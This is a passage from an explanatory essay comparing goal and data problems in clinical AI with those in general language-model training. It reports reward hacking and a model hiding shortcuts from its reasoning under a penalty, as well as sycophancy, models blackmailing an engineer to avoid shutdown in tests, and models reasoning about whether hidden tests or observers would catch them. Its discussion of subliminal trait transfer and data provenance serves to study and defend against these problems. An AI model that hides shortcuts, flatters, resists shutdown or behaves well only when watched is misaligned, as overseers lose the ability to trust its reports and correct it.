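The 2025 study focused on accuracy and the cost of tests, and Microsoft doesn't appear to have published a comparison by race, sex or income for the 2026 results. An average can't substitute for one. Suppose the system is right for 85% of patients in a majority group and 65% in a minority that makes up a tenth of the cases. Its average would be

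0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 65% = 83%

In this invented example, the minority patients would still be much better off with the system than with physicians who were right 36% of the time. A hospital could reasonably prefer a system that helps everyone but helps some people more. But it would need results for each group to know whether its system does that.

Results by group might not be enough to reveal bias either. In Wang and colleagues' study, the models were almost equally accurate for Black and White versions, yet their urgency ratings were skewed in one direction. Accuracy measures the size of errors, so it can be the same for two groups whose errors go in opposite directions.

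The journal cases also leave out patients whose illness nobody recognized, because each case ends with a diagnosis that doctors eventually reached. The heart models' training data leaves out untested patients in much the same way. The journal cases include no healthy patients either, so the 2025 study could not measure false alarms. And a simulated patient can get any test the system orders, while a real patient may be unable to afford the test or take time off work for it.

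MAI-DxO's internal debate does not guarantee fairness. The role that challenges the leading diagnosis may catch a hasty conclusion, but it is given only one description of the patient. Testing whether race affects the result would require running the same case again with the patient described as a different race. Nori and colleagues put the cost of running the model at about 15 cents per case, so testing all 304 journal cases in two versions would cost less than $100, although a reliable test would need several repetitions.

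Microsoft has also begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, according to a Korean news report (박, 2026, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*). The study could compare the system's errors across groups if the researchers follow up both the patients it diagnoses and those it classifies as healthy.

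## Lessons for specifying goals and sourcing data in general AI systems

Microsoft's diagnostic system runs on a general-purpose language model, so its behavior depends partly on goals and data that have little to do with medicine. Developers of general-purpose models, like developers of clinical ones, pick something to optimize, find labels for it, test the result and, ideally, record where the data came from. Researchers have documented faults at each step. The parallels with medicine are mostly inferences, because nobody designed the experiments on general AI to test them.

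### When a reward stands in for the goal

"Ill" can be hard to define, but "helpful" and "honest" are harder, and nobody can write a formula for them. Developers therefore often use a reward model, a second model that scores a chatbot's answers. To build one, they ask people to compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. The reward model learns scores that reproduce those choices, commonly through the formula

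P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores mean the rater is equally likely to prefer either answer, and a one-point lead for A means a 73% chance that the rater prefers A. The developers then train the chatbot to give high-scoring answers. The score is a proxy for a good answer, much as cost was a proxy for illness in the care-management algorithm.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer think that what went wrong with the cost model can also happen in other important social sectors. The title of their paper, about predicting A while hoping for B, echoes a 1975 management article by Steven Kerr about organizations that reward one thing while hoping for another. Extending the argument to chatbots is an inference, and "rewarding" fits them better than "predicting" does. The cost model only predicted spending, and patients didn't run up bills to get into the program.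 A chatbot, however, produces the answers that the reward model scores, so training can lead it to give answers that score well without being good.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. The usual version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Random error alone can cause a mild form of the problem. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow the same bell curve. If developers pick the highest-scoring of many answers, on average half of its lead over the average answer is real quality and half is luck. They still get a better answer than a random pick would give them, but they overestimate how much better. The problem becomes serious when the model can do something that raises the score but lowers the quality. More training can then make the answers worse while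 the scores keep rising.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case that Google came across by accident. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, also applied to the reasoning the model writes before an answer. The penalty was meant to discourage shortcuts, but the model could also reduce it by no longer mentioning them.

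Cheng (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But features of the solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of the model's shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

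These figures measure different things. If shortcuts increased by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. So the model probably still disclosed most of its shortcuts, but in fewer or different words. Anyone who judged the run by counting the words would have concluded that the problem had more than halved, even though it had grown.

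The run was small and not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. A hospital could make the same mistake with sepsis. If managers punished wards for high recorded sepsis rates, and the definition of sepsis required a blood culture, staff could lower the recorded rate by ordering fewer cultures.

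### What raters approve

People's ratings are labels, and raters make mistakes just as radiologists do. In the label-error formula, *d* is then the share of right answers that raters approve, and *a* is the share of wrong answers they approve. Suppose two chatbots answer difficult questions, one plainly and the other persuasively.

| Invented example | Plain chatbot | Persuasive chatbot |
|---|---|---|
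| Right answers | 70% | 60% |
| Right answers that raters approve | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong answers that raters approve | 30% | 80% |
| All answers that raters approve | 72% | 86% |

The persuasive chatbot is wrong more often but gets more approval, so training on approval would favor it. A chatbot can raise *a* just by sounding more certain. A diagnostic model in training can learn to repeat doctors' missed diagnoses, but it can't make doctors miss more of them.

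Raters may also approve of an answer because it flatters them. Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists it among the common failures that researchers now measure with benchmarks and automated audits.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of its release because the model had become too flattering. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. It thought this and other changes had together weakened the reward that kept flattery in check. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, it's unclear from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

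OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users before release, and they seemed to like it. The trial provided little independent evidence, because people who enjoy flattery will approve of it in a trial as well as in training. Testing a diagnostic model against diagnoses from the same doctors who labeled its training data has the same weakness.

One remedy from medicine is to check a sample of labels by a method that doesn't have the same fault. For a chatbot, that could mean paying experts to work out whether an answer is right before they read the chatbot's argument for it. This is practical for a question about tax law but less so for advice about a marriage.

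### Training on the test

Developers can also fool themselves by training a model on cases that closely resemble the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened at Anthropic. Earlier tests had put AI models in fictional dilemmas where they could reach a goal by acting unethically, and some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude 4, then Anthropic's main model family, also did badly on these tests.

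To fix this, the researchers first used Claude to generate tens of thousands of similar dilemmas, picked about 10,000 transcripts in which it had resisted the temptation, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. This helped only a little. The training worked much better when they had Claude explain its ethical reasons in the transcripts, and better still with more data.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehavior on the test |
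|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two methods look equally good on the test, but training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without reducing it much.

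The advice conversations look less like the test, since the person faces the dilemma and Claude only comments on it. The model trained on them still had the best overall result in an older version of the audit, which makes it more likely that it learned something general about how to behave.

This evidence comes from one company's tests of its own models. The researchers also compared many datasets on the same test, so the best dataset's score may be partly due to luck, as in the mild form of Goodhart's law. The separate audit makes luck a less likely explanation, but it too covers only some of the ways a model could misbehave.

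A clinical model can similarly do well on an unrepresentative evaluation. The ECG models ranked catheterized patients well but ranked patients who had not been catheterized worse than chance. The catheterized patients were unrepresentative because doctors chose whom to catheterize, whereas Anthropic's researchers made their evaluation unrepresentative by training on cases like it.

In one of the failed attempts, Kutasov and colleagues used their reward model's scores to choose which transcripts to train on. This worked even worse than asking a language model whether Claude had resisted the temptation. They think the reward model, like Claude, was poor at judging appropriate behavior in these situations. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, without the software tools that let a model act on its own. If the reward model's training had the same gap, its problem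 resembled that of a skin cancer model trained mostly on light skin.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers increasingly train language models on text that other models wrote, so one model's faults can pass to the next. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin et al., 2026) describes an example from Anthropic's technical report on Claude 4. Anthropic had inadvertently trained an early version on false statements generated by Claude 3, and the new model repeated them. A careful reader could in principle have found those statements in the data.

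Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a trait can also pass between models when there is nothing for a reader to find. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) summarize the experiment in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*:

1. The researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved owls.
2. They had it generate training data on unrelated subjects, such as sequences of numbers, and filtered out any reference to the trait.
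3. They trained a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the sequences without telling it anything about owls.
4. They asked the student for its favorite animal. It chose owls 48 percentage points more often than before.

Number sequences also passed on broader misbehavior from a badly behaved teacher, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

Gisler and colleagues then tested ordinary language, using a teacher model that preferred dolphins to paraphrase sentences about other things. A second model removed any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Student models trained on the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students whose teacher had no preferred animal. The difference was still 18 points when the teacher paraphrased sentences that insulted dolphins. But the effect was strong for only two of the five animals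 tested, and the study used just one small model.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters outside the laboratory. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect depends on a training method called LoRA, which adds a small set of adjustable weights to a model without changing the original ones. They saw no transfer when they adjusted all the weights. Transfer also depended heavily on the model's opening instructions. In one case, a student model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when given its training instructions, but in only 13.0% when given none. The untrained model mentioned them in 8.9%.

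Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, agree that LoRA makes a large difference. After training on about 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest possible LoRA add-on named cats as its favorite animal 87% of the time, versus 3% for a student whose weights could all change. But they found that other common ways of restraining a model's training, as well as adding more varied data, also strengthen the transfer. The trait still seems to appear with full training, but only after far more data. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can't assume that limiting how much a model changes will protect it.

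Transfer is strongest when the teacher and student come from the same original model. Researchers have also found it between different models, but it was weak or the text contained subtle traces of the trait.

The closest clinical parallel to the owl experiment may be the X-ray models that identified race from images in which radiologists couldn't see it. In both cases, data can carry information that people don't notice. But a second reading could correct a wrong label on an X-ray, while every number sequence in the owl experiment is an acceptable answer to the question, so correcting the sequences one by one would achieve nothing.

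### What a record of origin would need to contain

Gisler and colleagues suggest that even when data look harmless and filters fail, tracking the data's origin and testing the model that generated them may still work. Tracking would require much more specific records than developers usually publish. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, for example, mentions "vetted instruction tuning data" and "human preference and tool-use data", but an outsider can't trace the data from these descriptions.

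Chang and Zhu (2026), in *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution*, propose a minimum record for synthetic data and check their own data against it. Their company generates Japanese speech that imitates care workers handing over to the next shift. They could link every recording in their sample to its transcript and the facts it was meant to contain. But they couldn't tell exactly which model had produced each one, because they had recorded names, such as a product's general label, that can later refer to a different model. They also hadn't kept version numbers for an instruction used to check the data.

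The table combines their proposal with what the transfer experiments suggest. The right-hand column is partly inference, since nobody appears to have tested such a record against a hidden trait.

| Record | What it could help to find |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the generating model, and the original model it came from | Whether teacher and student share an origin, which makes transfer more likely |
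| The generator's full instructions | A line such as "you love owls", which never appears in the data |
| The filters, and the items they removed | Gaps in the data, and faults in the models that did the filtering |
| The training run that used each dataset, and its settings | Whether conditions favored transfer |
| The same details for earlier models in the chain | A fault from several steps back |

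*NeMo Data Designer* (2026), a technical report on software for generating data, points out that synthetic data are "selected, not merely generated". This is a reason to keep the removed items, which are a little like untested patients in that the final dataset can't show what is missing.

The last row would be the hardest to fill in. Hong and colleagues traced the ancestry of 15 families of AI models by hand and recorded 2,778 links, including cases where one model had generated, filtered or judged another's data. Some sources were nine steps from the final model. One family, OLMo 3, had 681 datasets, models and other sources in its ancestry. Hong and colleagues could map only what developers had disclosed, so the real chains are probably longer.

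Even a complete record would only help an auditor identify which sources could have caused a behavior. As Chang and Zhu stress, proving that a source did cause it takes further experiments, such as retraining the model without that source. If the teacher's trait came from its own training rather than an instruction, someone would also have to test the teacher for that trait, and they might not think to check for a preference for owls.

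Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) offer a partial answer in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*. Their method looks for a trait without knowing what it is. It trains copies of one model on several datasets from the same teacher and compares how the weights change. Useful skills change the weights by different amounts, because a coding dataset and a dialogue dataset call for different skills. A trait that affects everything the teacher writes should change them by about the same amount each time. The method therefore favors changes that are consistent across datasets:

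direction of the trait ∝ *S*⁻¹ × average change in the weights

where *S* measures how much the changes vary between datasets. The researchers can then exaggerate the change in that direction and see what the model starts talking about. This recovered the animal preferences in their experiments.

The method returns a direction even when there is no trait, so people still have to interpret the result. It also assumes that the tasks don't require the trait. And it works only if people know which datasets came from the same teacher, which is another reason to keep the record.

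### Where the comparison with medicine fails

Clinicians can often check a measurement or diagnosis against an independent reference standard. An arterial blood test can show that an oximeter reading is wrong, and a biopsy can show that a dermatologist's diagnosis is wrong. Some work by general AI systems can be checked in a similar way, since a computer can verify a formal proof or run a program, but many goals have no independent standard. Anthropic judges Claude's behavior partly against a constitution that the company wrote itself, and Claude helped write and revise the training examples. This may work well, but it isn't an independent measurement of good conduct.

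*Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (2025) gives the example of developers who have too few MRI scans of a certain brain tumor. They can generate artificial scans, train a model on them, and then measure how well it recognizes real tumors. If the artificial scans are poor, this test will reveal it. But a developer who generates artificial examples of wise advice has no set of advice verified as wise to test the model on.

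This is a difference of degree, because some medical questions have no reference standard either. Nobody can measure how much of a patient's pain comes from the knee, or know whether a patient would have woken up if doctors had continued life support.

A more serious difference is that a capable language model might behave differently because an auditor is watching, while a model that reads X-rays inherits errors passively and doesn't react to an audit. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, has published reasoning in which a model working on an impossible coding task considered whether hidden tests would catch what it did. In another excerpt, a model decided to obey an instruction not to use code after reasoning that somebody could see if it used any.

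A good test result is then harder to interpret, since the model may behave well only when it predicts that its behavior will be checked. A related problem is that a model may have been trained on descriptions of the test. To guard against this, Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models whose initial training had ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. Researchers who test a skin cancer model don't need this precaution, because skin lesions aren't affected by what is published about them.

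In the Google run, training made the penalized words rarer and left the shortcuts in place, which could happen without the model recognizing that anyone was measuring it. A clinical model does not respond to its evaluators. It can also affect its own future training data, as BEACON's alarms probably did, but only because people respond to the model.

Finally, a goal can be flawed even when a system treats all groups equally. A chatbot that flatters everyone equally would pass a comparison between groups like the one in the cost audit, and so would an oximeter that read three points too high on every patient. Comparing the oximeter's readings with arterial blood measurements would immediately reveal its error, but testing the chatbot for flattery would first require someone to decide how much agreement is too much.
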